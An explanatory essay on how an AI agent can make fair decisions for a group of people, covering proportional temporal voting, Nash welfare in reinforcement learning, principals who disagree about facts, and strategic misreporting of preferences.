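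A plan cannot always give every group a share based on its size alone, a simpler rule that ignores how often the members agree. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose twelve people are planning six evenings. On the first evening they form three groups of four, each with its own favourite. On the other five, everyone wants something different. By size alone, any two people are owed one evening in six, so in any pair that agrees on the first evening, at least one person must get an evening they like. The first evening can satisfy only one group of four. In each of the other two groups, at least three people must be satisfied on later evenings, or two members would form a pair with nothing. Each later evening can satisfy only one person, so this would take six evenings, and only five are left.

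Phillips and colleagues also found that a planner can always meet some guarantees stronger than extended justified representation. One of these is quick to check. Another is full justified representation, but *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) notes that the known method for constructing a plan that meets it doesn't run in polynomial time.

If the planner knows everybody's preferences for every round, it can use proportional approval voting. This rule gives each person 1 point for their first approved decision, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, then maximises the total. Each person's points grow roughly like a logarithm, so the rule behaves much like Nash welfare. It too selects six operas and four matches, and it satisfies extended justified representation. Finding the plan with the highest total is NP-hard, but Chandak and colleagues prove that a faster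 version, which improves one decision at a time, also satisfies this property.

Proportional rules have also been tested on the Moral Machine dataset, which records people's judgements about dilemmas for self-driving cars. A separate model was trained to predict the judgements of each country's respondents, and the models' predictions served as votes on new dilemmas. When the countries disagreed substantially, the proportional rules spread utility much more evenly than a single model trained on everybody's answers. Pooling people's data before making decisions can therefore obscure a minority's views, so that no rule the planner applies later can take them into account.

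Approval ballots don't record how much people like each option, so a film someone finds tolerable counts as much as their favorite. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) instead uses rankings, which distinguish a first choice from a second but don't measure how much more someone prefers the first.

### When decisions arrive one at a time

Friends rarely plan ten evenings at once. If the agent has to plan each evening without knowing what people will want later, it can still keep a record of whose preferences it has already met.

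Sequential Phragmén, a rule derived from an 1890s voting method, gives each decision a load of 1. The people who approve the decision share this load, with more going to those who have carried less so far. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load among its supporters as low as possible. Suppose six people want opera and four want football on each of ten evenings. The first opera would give its supporters a load of 1/6 each, and the first match would give its supporters 1/4 each, so opera wins. A second opera would bring the opera supporters to 1/3 each, so the second evening goes to football. After ten evenings, with six operas and four matches, everyone has a load of exactly 1. Chandak and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies proportional justified representation.

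Elkind and colleagues proved that no rule can always provide the stronger guarantee, extended justified representation, without seeing future preferences. An earlier example from Chandak and colleagues shows how the method of equal shares, which needs to know only the number of rounds, can fall short. Each person starts with a budget of 1, and the supporters of a winning option pay for it. Eight people share sixteen decisions, at a price of ½ each. Five of them always agree with one another, while the other three agree for ten rounds and then disagree about everything. The five win the first ten rounds, because each of them pays only 0.1 per decision, and then run out of money. The other three each get two of the remaining six decisions, whereas extended justified representation would have given at least one of them three.

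Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting: Fairness in Long-Term Decision Making*, compares simpler rules that give people more weight after they lose. One of them, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. In a group of n people, nobody goes 2n − 2 rounds in a row without a decision they approve, so among three friends, no one has four bad weekends in a row. But the rule isn't proportional, since it alternates between opera and football even when the group has six opera lovers and four football fans.

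Perpetual PAV, which gives a person with s past wins a weight of 1/(s + 1), is proportional in that example. But events that everybody enjoys can reduce a minority's influence. Suppose Ana and Ben have won twice and Cal never has. Their combined weight is 2/3 and Cal's is 1, so Cal gets the next choice. If the three friends first have two dinners that everybody enjoys, Ana and Ben's combined weight becomes 2/5 and Cal's becomes 1/3, so Ana and Ben get the next choice instead. Somebody who controls the agenda could add such dinners to reduce Cal's influence.

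Lackner calls protection against this "independence of uncontroversial decisions." The requirement is sensible when people can manipulate the agenda, but more debatable when they can't, because Cal really enjoyed the dinners and is no longer so far behind.

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens*, prove that no rule based only on a count of wins, or only on a count of losses, can limit how long somebody waits. Under such a rule, a person who starts with a long run of wins can then lose for an arbitrarily long time. Of the eight rules in Lackner's paper, only Perpetual Consensus is proportional in simple cases, ignores uncontroversial decisions and limits losing streaks. After each decision, it takes a total of n points, where n is the group's size, from the winning option's supporters who had positive weight, then gives everybody one point. Its known limit on losing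 streaks grows with the square of n, so the guarantee is weak for a large group.

Lackner also simulated random serial dictatorship, in which people narrow down the options in random order. It is fair on average, but it did worse than most rules that keep track of past decisions. *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, by Lackner et al., applies similar ideas to public budgets that residents vote on year after year. One goal is equal welfare for different types of voters in the long run, even if some years are unequal.

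### Does fairness get cheaper over time?

The group utility given up for fairness may fall as a plan gets longer, because the agent has more room to make up for losses. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) shows that whether it falls depends on how much fairness people want.

The most modest of the group guarantees is justified representation. When there are at least as many rounds as people, and everyone approves at least one option in every round, it requires only that each person approve at least one decision. Teh's bound implies that the share of group utility lost is at most

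(√n − 1)² / ℓ,

where n is the number of people and ℓ the number of rounds. For four people and ten evenings the loss is at most 10%, and for four people and a hundred evenings it is at most 1%. The agent has to satisfy each person only once, so this takes up a shrinking part of the plan.

Proportional representation can greatly reduce total utility, however long the plan is. Consider 100 people, of whom ten share a favourite activity and the other 90 each like something different. Maximising total utility would mean choosing the shared favourite in every round, for a utility of 10 each time.

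| Rounds | Loss if everyone gets one good round | Loss if everyone gets a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40.5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 81% |

With proportional shares, 90% of the rounds go to activities that please only one person, and adding rounds doesn't change that percentage. Teh uses a similar structure to show that the highest possible group utility can exceed that of the best proportional plan by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n. This is a worst case, and the opera lovers and football fans lose only 13% because both groups are large.

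Teh also proves that finding the plan with the highest group utility under any of these guarantees is NP-hard, even if people's tastes never change. The problem becomes manageable when people fall into a few types, such as when ten friends are all either opera lovers or football fans.

### Fair chances or fair results

So far the agent has known what each decision would give everyone. When chance is involved, a plan can be fair before anyone knows the outcome and unfair afterwards. Diamond was concerned with fairness beforehand when he argued, against Harsanyi, that tossing a coin between Ana and Ben is fairer than simply giving Ana the prize.

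But the toss will leave one of them with nothing. Suppose a different coin toss decides whether both get a prize or neither does. Each person's chance is still one half, but they always end up equal. Anyone who prefers this second toss cares about fairness after the fact.

A planner can apply a welfare function either to people's expected utilities or to each possible outcome before averaging the scores. The table uses the square root of the product of two people's utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product when there is no uncertainty.

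| Option | Expected sum | Welfare of expected utilities | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the prize | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides who gets it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both or neither get one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets a smaller prize worth 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the only options are the coin toss for one prize and the two smaller prizes, the welfare of expected utilities selects the toss and expected welfare selects the smaller prizes. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same example to argue for expected welfare, because they want to avoid policies that are fair on average but unfair every time the agent carries them out.

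That is a good reason when the plan happens once. But expected welfare can't resolve Diamond's objection, because tossing a coin and handing Ana the prize both have an expected welfare of zero. A reasonable agent could choose by expected welfare and use fair chances to break ties. It would then pick the smaller prizes when they are available and toss a coin when they aren't.

The two approaches give more similar results when a decision is repeated. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for each of ten prizes, their expected welfare is about 4.7, compared with 5 if they take turns. A coin is therefore a reasonable way to choose a weekly film, though taking turns is slightly better.

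An agent that uses expected welfare must also choose its formula carefully. The product, its square root and its logarithm rank guaranteed outcomes identically, but their averages can rank gambles differently. An agent using the square root prefers the toss that gives a prize to both or neither over the smaller prizes. An agent using the logarithm rejects any gamble that might leave somebody with zero.

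### Planning for Nash welfare under chance

Computer scientists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When the agent plans for several people, each person gets a separate reward at every step. A person's utility is the total of their rewards over all steps, usually with later rewards counting for less.

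Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, apply Nash welfare before outcomes are known, by maximising the product of people's expected utilities. They extend to this setting an axiomatic argument for Nash welfare similar to the one Nash gave for bargaining. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can efficiently find the policy that maximises this product. Under that policy, each person's expected utility is at least 1/n of what it would be under the maximin policy, where n is the number of people.

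Learning the probabilities by trial and error is harder. Mandal and Gan prove that, in the worst case, the total shortfall while learning grows exponentially with the number of people. Part of this growth comes from measuring group benefit as a product of utilities, which can reach Hⁿ for n people if each person's utility can reach H.

Fan and colleagues instead maximise expected Nash welfare, which they prove is APX-hard, meaning that unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a planning problem. The agent sees one item at a time, and each action gives the item to a different person. A good policy is therefore a good division of the items, which other researchers had already shown to be hard to find. This construction involves no randomness. The problem is easier when welfare is judged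 before the fact, because the agent can randomise, which has the same effect as dividing the items into fractions.

Maximizing expected Nash welfare also requires memory. In Fan and colleagues' example, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives one unit. The agent must then give one unit to everybody except one person. An agent that remembers who gained first can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n, or a third for three people.

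Ordinary planning methods maximise a simple sum, so they don't need this kind of memory. An agent could add everyone's running total to its description of the current state, but the number of states would grow very quickly.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, adapts a standard method in which the agent learns a table of the future reward to expect from each action in each state. Their table stores a separate estimate for each person. Before acting, the agent adds these estimates to what people have already received and picks the action with the highest welfare. For example, suppose welfare is the product of people's rewards, and Ana has 6 so far and Ben has 2. One action should add 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and another should add 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben. The first action has the higher product of future rewards, at 4 against 3. With past rewards included, however, the totals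 are (10, 3) and (7, 5), which give products of 30 and 35, so the agent picks the second.

Tests of Welfare Q-Learning used two simulated grid worlds, with results averaged over 50 runs in each. In the first, a taxi served several routes and could carry only one passenger at a time. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. An agent maximising a weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made it serve every route. Another method, which switched between single-route policies every 227 steps, came close to Welfare Q-Learning. A version of Welfare Q-Learning without memory of past gains did worse on both measures.

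In the second world, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. Switching between single-goal policies worked less well because the agent walked past useful items nearby. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the numerical value of swords, the weighted-sum agent collected them and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance. The three goals were types of resource, so this result shows the benefit of scale invariance but is little evidence of how people would judge the outcome.

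The algorithm has two weaknesses. First, the table stores averages, so the agent can mistake fair chances for fair results. If an action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the table records (0.5, 0.5), and the agent prefers it to a guaranteed (0.45, 0.45), which is the choice Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Second, their proof that the table converges requires small changes in the table to have only small effects on the next update. This seems to fail when actions tie. Estimates of (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same Nash welfare, so a tiny change can switch the update from one to the other.

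### Algorithms for group trips

Operations researchers, who study methods for planning and scheduling, have treated group trips as a search problem for years. According to a survey by Cheng and colleagues, this work usually starts from the tourist trip design problem, in which a planner chooses which sights to visit and in what order. The program is given each traveller's preferences at the start, as a fixed list of numbers.

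Because there are too many itineraries to check them all, these programs use search heuristics that find good plans without guaranteeing the best one. Tabu search repeatedly makes small changes to an itinerary, such as swapping two sights, and temporarily forbids reversing recent changes so that it doesn't keep returning to the same itineraries. Evolutionary algorithms keep a collection of itineraries, combine parts of the better ones and make random changes.

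Both methods can use almost any score, so a programmer can replace the sum with Nash welfare without redesigning the search. Neither provides the guarantees of an exact solution, but the agent can check whether the finished plan meets some of them. If the parts are independent, it can check proportionality up to one issue by finding, for each traveller, the single change that would help them most. For ten travellers, it can check every subgroup, since there are only 1,023.

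Some planners also let the group split up. In the "joining-and-forking" approach, which Alatiyyah used in 2025, travellers separate when their preferences differ, then meet again later. The program has to plan several routes that bring people back to the same place at the same time.

Splitting up can help everybody if people don't lose much by being apart. Suppose the opera lovers and football fans split up every evening, and each person loses c per evening from missing the rest of the group. Everyone gets 10(1 − c) over the ten evenings. Compared with six operas and four matches together, the opera lovers prefer splitting if c is below 0.4, and the football fans prefer it if c is below 0.6. Between those values, the two groups disagree about whether to split. The fixed penalty for splitting in GroupTravelBench can't capture such differences, because it doesn't depend on who would miss whom.

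The option to split also changes what the friends would agree to if they bargained. If c is 0.5, everyone can get 5 by splitting every evening, so the football fans have no reason to accept the proportional plan, which gives them 4. If splitting is the disagreement point, every plan that both sides would accept gives everyone exactly 5, which is also the maximin result.

Recent work connects group trips with the methods above more directly. Cheng and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) treat trip planning as a "crowd-aware" Markov decision process. Kogoya and colleagues (2026) combine bargaining theory with optimisation for several parties who each have several aims. These programs still plan only which sights to visit and in what order. They have no dialogue with the travellers, so they cannot detect that Cal's numbers are wrong or that Cal has changed their mind on Saturday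 morning.

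## What if the people disagree about the facts?

Ana and Ben may both want a hike if it is dry and a museum if it is wet, but disagree about whether it will rain. Harsanyi's weighted sum does not cover this case, because it assumes that everybody assigns each event the same probability. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if an agent's principals hold different beliefs and want a policy that no other policy dominates, the agent must shift weight over time towards the wishes of whoever better predicts what it observes.

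### A bet about a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and share it out. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | If red | If green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
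| All to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | (30, 0) | (0, 30) |

Alice values the second policy at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 under her own beliefs, and Bob values it at 27 under his. Both therefore prefer it to splitting the cake, even though it amounts to a bet on something neither of them cares about.

A robot with fixed weights would never carry out this policy. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives Alice the cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it. The colour matters only when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot could use it to break a tie. Whatever the value of r, either Alice or Bob expects at most 20, so the robot is worse than the bet for at least one of them,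 by that person's own beliefs.

### How the weights move

The reason is easiest to see from the moment before the robot observes anything. If the agent can randomise between policies, an undominated policy must maximise a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, and Bob's, calculated with his. These starting weights are fixed. But each expectation is itself a sum over everything the agent might observe, with each term multiplied by the probability that the person gave to that observation. The agent can choose its action separately for each observation, so after observing o it should maximise

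w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability she gave to the agent's observations so far, given the actions it took, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she would now expect. Bob's terms are defined the same way. In a plan with many steps, the agent repeats the multiplication after each observation.

With equal starting weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one, giving 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake. Alice and Bob would also want the split in that case, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

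The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The agent behaves as if either Alice is right about the world and only her wishes count, or Bob is right and only his count, and it is finding out which. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a longer version of the work, calls this hidden fact a fiction. Alice's weight rises after a red cake only because she and Bob both wanted a deal in which it would, not because the cake is evidence that her enjoyment matters more than his. If they had held the same beliefs, the agent would have multiplied both weights by the same number and followed Harsanyi's formula throughout.

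Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that moved across a grid on behalf of two simulated principals. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so that a fifth of moves would go wrong. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move cut the second principal's relative weight by a fifth, and after eight in a row the agent turned towards goal 1.

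In a slippery world, the first move went wrong. The first principal had given that outcome a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. An agent that works this way should probably not let anyone report complete certainty.

Small errors also add up. Suppose Alice thinks that 60% of a long series of cakes will be red and Bob thinks 50%. If 60 of the first 100 are red, Alice's weight becomes about 7.5 times Bob's. After 300 cakes in the same proportion, it is about 420 times his. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found something similar for consumers in an economy. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine whose share vanishes in the long run.

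### What the result assumes

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the agent. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither wants to change their mind as a result. The algebra works for any two sets of probabilities, even without this assumption. But if the assumption fails, the bet may be a mistake for both sides.

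Suppose Alice and Bob both began by thinking red and green equally likely. Each then saw a separate clue that is right 90% of the time. Alice's pointed to red and Bob's to green. If they share their clues, the clues cancel out and both return to 50%. The bet is then worth only 15 to each, so both prefer to split the cake. An agent that acted on the beliefs they held before sharing would have arranged a bet that neither would want afterward.

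The disagreement must therefore remain after people have discussed their views. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) lists three sources of differing beliefs: private information, different starting assumptions, and errors in learning from evidence, such as overconfidence. Rational people who started with the same assumptions and now know each other's views cannot keep disagreeing because of private information alone. So the agent should ask people what they have seen, share it, and ask for their beliefs again. Critch suggests that Alice might even trade some of her weight for what Bob knows.

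The principals must also stick to the policy after one of them has lost. If the robot finds a red cake, Bob would much rather have half than nothing. If the loser can always force a split, the bet is worth no more than splitting. But commitment doesn't have to be perfect. If the loser forces a split with probability q, the bet is worth 27 − 7q to each principal beforehand, which is more than the 20 from splitting unless q is 1.

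Longer plans are more fragile, because a principal who leaves may take money or labour that the winner needs. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step by running 100 simulations from that point. In the world without slips, the second principal still expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, when their expectations fell sharply. Nobody in the experiment could withdraw, so it shows when a principal would be tempted to leave but not how much damage a departure would do.

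### Everyone accepts, and somebody gets nothing

Before the robot sees the cake, Alice's and Bob's expected points from the bet add up to 54. But the bet will deliver only 30, whatever the colour, while a split would deliver 40. If their points are comparable, the robot knows in advance that the bet will lose a quarter of the highest possible group utility and leave someone with zero. Alice and Bob know this too, but each expects the other to lose.

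Alice and Bob accept the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong, which makes it harder to defend than a lottery that gives both a fair chance. If a coin decided who got the whole cake, each would value the gamble at 15 and refuse it.

The bet doesn't look good even if one of them has exactly the right probability. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove for a market model that an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by people's differing beliefs cannot be Pareto-optimal under any single true distribution. In the cake example, if the true chance of red is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with a probability of 70% and otherwise split it, which is still worth 27 to Alice but 6 to Bob.

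Bob knew the terms and agreed to them, which seems a good defense of the outcome when only one cake is at stake. It is less convincing for an agent that runs a household for years, because the person who is worst at forecasting gradually loses influence over matters unrelated to forecasting. The agent could limit the damage by choosing at random, with equal odds, between giving the whole cake to whoever was right and splitting it. The loser would then have an even chance of half a cake. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob would each expect 23.5 points beforehand, 3.5 fewer than if whoever was right always got the whole cake.

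### Spurious unanimity

A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement may not be a reason to do anything. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and wants that to happen. Everyone else expects only a little extra convenience and wants the old way of life to continue. The two groups cannot both be right about what the bridge will bring. Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people agree on a choice but disagree about both what will happen and what would be good.

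He argues that an impartial observer needs reasons to prefer one option, and that a bare list of preferences doesn't provide them. The reasons have to come from the people themselves, and here those reasons conflict. On this view, the observer is obliged neither to build the bridge nor to reject it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker case in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, calling it off 0 and dying −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but their combined utility will be −4 whoever wins.

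How far this applies to an AI agent depends on its job. Mongin's observer judges what is good for a society, whereas Alice and Bob's robot is closer to a contractor carrying out its owners' agreement. Critch and Russell worry that if shared agents are less attractive to their owners, people will buy separate ones, and nations may race to build competing military systems. That is a serious reason to let owners settle some disagreements by betting. But Alice and Bob can bet money with each other without involving the robot, so a family can have its robot divide food sensibly and still bet.

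### Pooling beliefs first

The main alternative is for the agent to form one set of probabilities and use it for everybody. Gilboa and colleagues derive this approach by applying the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If the agent maximises expected utility and is indifferent between two such options whenever everybody else is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs.

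If the robot pooled the beliefs with equal weights, it would start with a 50% chance of red and split the cake whatever the colour. It could still learn who forecasts well by updating the average with Bayes' rule. After a red cake, Alice's beliefs would then count for more, but her wishes would not. Under Critch and Russell's policy, her wishes would count for more too.

The drawback is that Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, and each expects to lose seven points when the robot refuses it. This conflict is unavoidable. Mongin describes a theorem about a planner who follows every unanimous preference and also maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities. If people differ in both beliefs and tastes, either the planner copies one person's beliefs or tastes, or no such planner exists. Peitler and Schlag note that later rules avoid this result by weakening either the Pareto condition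 or the planner's rationality.

Someone must also choose the weights for the average, and Gilboa and colleagues' theorem doesn't supply them. Equal weights would be odd if Alice had seen the baker's order and Bob was guessing.

Averaging can go wrong even when everybody gives the same probability. Mongin imagines two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn with only a few white balls, and put it back. To add numbers, suppose 10% are white. Each must judge how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other person probably hasn't, and so gives "even" a probability of 10%. If both report 10%, the average is 10% too. But the two reports together show that both people drew a white ball, so the total is two and the probability of "even" should be 100%.

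The agent can avoid this mistake by pooling people's evidence instead of their conclusions. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that the restricted Pareto principle can contradict what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would know enough to pool that information. Averaging makes more sense for the disagreement that remains after pooling.

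### Allowing useful risks without settling bets

Refusing every plan that involves disagreement would rule out too much. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower test. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single belief would lead both to prefer it.

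A risky investment can pass. In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. By his estimate, he gains $0.8 million on average. Both would still want the deal if they shared Barry's belief, because the deal's purpose is to move the risk to someone who can bear it.

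This distinction is useful to an agent planning a weekend. "Hike if it's dry, museum if it's wet" can benefit both Ana and Ben whatever the chance of rain. "If it's dry, Ana decides everything on Sunday; if it's wet, Ben does" may appeal to them only because each expects to be the one who decides. To apply the test, the agent needs to know their utilities and that they accept the change, but not their probabilities. Blume and colleagues point out that the test can be intransitive. A second plan may pass against the first and a third against the second, while the third fails against the first. The test therefore works better for checking one proposed change than for ranking a long list of plans.

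Brunnermeier and colleagues compare total welfare instead. They describe two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down, each 90% sure of being right. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. Their criterion rejects a choice if it lowers total welfare under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. It also rejects the cake bet, because the total is 30 points with the bet and 40 without it. But the criterion requires utilities that can be compared between people, and it doesn't settle cases where a plan raises the total under one person's beliefs and lowers it under another's. After reviewing these proposals, Blume and colleagues see no particularly compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ.

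The problem can arise even when people have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the chance of some event is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse for Bob. Keeping the current policy gives both 0. Neither will say that the current policy is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the chance were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. Yet the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 whether or not the event happens.

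Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's beliefs are vague and their tastes are diverse enough, a planner who respects every shared refusal of this kind must generally ignore all but one person's tastes. They recommend respecting such refusals only where tastes don't conflict. For every combination of one plausible belief from each person, the planner must then keep at least one weighted average of those beliefs. If Ann's range were 60% to 80% and Bob's 20% to 30%, the planner would have to keep at least one probability between 30% and 60%, so it could not adopt only Ann's 80%.

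## Will people report their preferences truthfully?

So far Ana, Ben and Cal have rated every weekend honestly. But anyone who knows how the agent combines the ratings, and roughly what the others will say, may get a better weekend by lying. The same goes for a software agent that reports on someone's behalf.

### A profitable lie under every rule

Each line of the table shows a lie by one friend while the other two stay honest.

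| Rule | Honest choice | False report | New scores (A, B, C) | New choice | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | Cal rates the plans 0, 10, 10 | 19, 25, 20 | B | 1 → 4 |
| Maximin | C | Ana rates C at 3 | 1, 4, 3 | B | 5 → 8 |
| Product | B | Cal rates B at 1 | 90, 56, 125 | C | 4 → 5 |

Adding up the ratings rewards exaggeration, so Cal rates the hike as low as possible and every other plan as high as possible. Maximin compares plans only by their lowest rating, so Ana pretends that the city trip would make her miserable. Under the product rule, Cal gives the compromise a falsely low rating to get the favourite chosen instead.

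Ana's lie raises group utility from 15 to 19, so lying isn't always bad for the group. Lying can also backfire on the liar. If Ana and Ben had rated the city trip 4 instead of 5, Cal's lie under the product would have sent everyone on the hike, by 90 to 80.

Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help. Cal's exaggerated ratings become 0, 1 and 1, and the cabin still beats the hike by 2.1 to 2.0. The agent also can't expect the others to stay honest. If it adds up the ratings without rescaling them, Ana can answer Cal by rating both the cabin and the city trip 0, and the hike wins again by 19 to 17. If everybody does this, the ratings show little more than which plans each person supports.

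### Gibbard's theorems

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under a rule, then one person is a dictator, whose favourite plan always wins. This holds when at least three plans can win, people may rank the plans in any order, the rule doesn't use chance, and no money changes hands.

Gibbard's version, from 1973, covers any procedure, including 0-to-10 ratings and rounds of haggling. A person has a dominant strategy if one way of acting serves them at least as well as any other, no matter what everyone else does. When there are three or more possible outcomes, only a dictatorship always gives everybody a dominant strategy.

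In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. If such a procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy, it must pick at random among procedures in which either one person chooses from a fixed menu or only two outcomes can win. For example, the agent could let a randomly chosen friend decide, or it could draw two of the three plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. The second method gives expected utilities of (9.3, 8.3, 2).

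Under both methods, no one loses by being honest, but both can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Letting a random friend decide is, as before, worse for all three than a coin toss between the hike and the cabin. If the list also included the damp campsite and the cousin's house move, one draw in ten would require the friends to vote between those two.

The theorems don't apply when the agent knows preferences follow certain patterns. Suppose the friends must agree on how long to drive. Each has an ideal time and likes other times less the further they are from it. The agent can ask for everyone's ideal and choose the median. If the answers are one, two and five hours, the drive takes two. The person who wants five hours can't change this by saying ten, and the person who wants one hour can, by lying, only make the drive longer.

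The three weekends also fit this pattern if the agent knows in advance that nobody would rank the cabin last. If the agent picks the median favourite, which is the hike, the friends can safely be honest, but Cal still gets 1.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show what the theorems imply for AI systems that learn from many people's comparisons of possible outputs. Under one existing method, a single person can make the result almost worthless to the group by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But any method that completely rules out such lies achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the highest possible group utility, where k is the number of people.

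One method estimates how much each person values each feature of the outcome, then takes the median for each feature. With enough data, people gain almost nothing by lying. This guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which a trip planner usually can't do. For instance, a cheaper hotel is often further from the centre.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments offer another way around Gibbard's theorems. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism selects the plan with the highest sum of utilities, then charges each person for the utility the others lose because that person takes part. If a point is worth the same amount of money to each friend, the agent can state these payments in points.

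| Person | Highest total for the others without this person | Others' total on the hike | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 (cabin) | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 12 (cabin) | 11 | 1 |
| Cal | 19 (hike) | 19 | 0 |

The figure in the second column doesn't depend on what the person reports. Ana's utility minus her payment therefore equals her own utility plus the others' reported total, minus a number she can't change. She does best when the agent picks the plan with the highest total, and reporting honestly makes the agent pick that plan. If Cal tries the earlier lie, the group goes to the cabin, but Cal must pay 19 − 15 = 4. Cal's utility minus the payment is then 0, compared with 1 for an honest report.

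These payments get people to report honestly when the agent maximizes total utility, but they don't make the outcome fair. The friends still go on the hike, and their utilities after payments are (9, 8, 1). The agent can't give Cal the two points that Ana and Ben paid, because Cal could then gain by exaggerating. If Cal claimed to value the cabin at 4.9 instead of 4, the hike would still win by 20 to 19.9, but Ana and Ben would each owe Cal 1.9.

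The mechanism also works for a sum with fixed weights. If Cal's ratings count double, the cabin wins by 23 to 21, but Cal has to pay 2 points for it, while Ana and Ben pay nothing. Cal, whom the weights should protect, ends up with 2 instead of 1.

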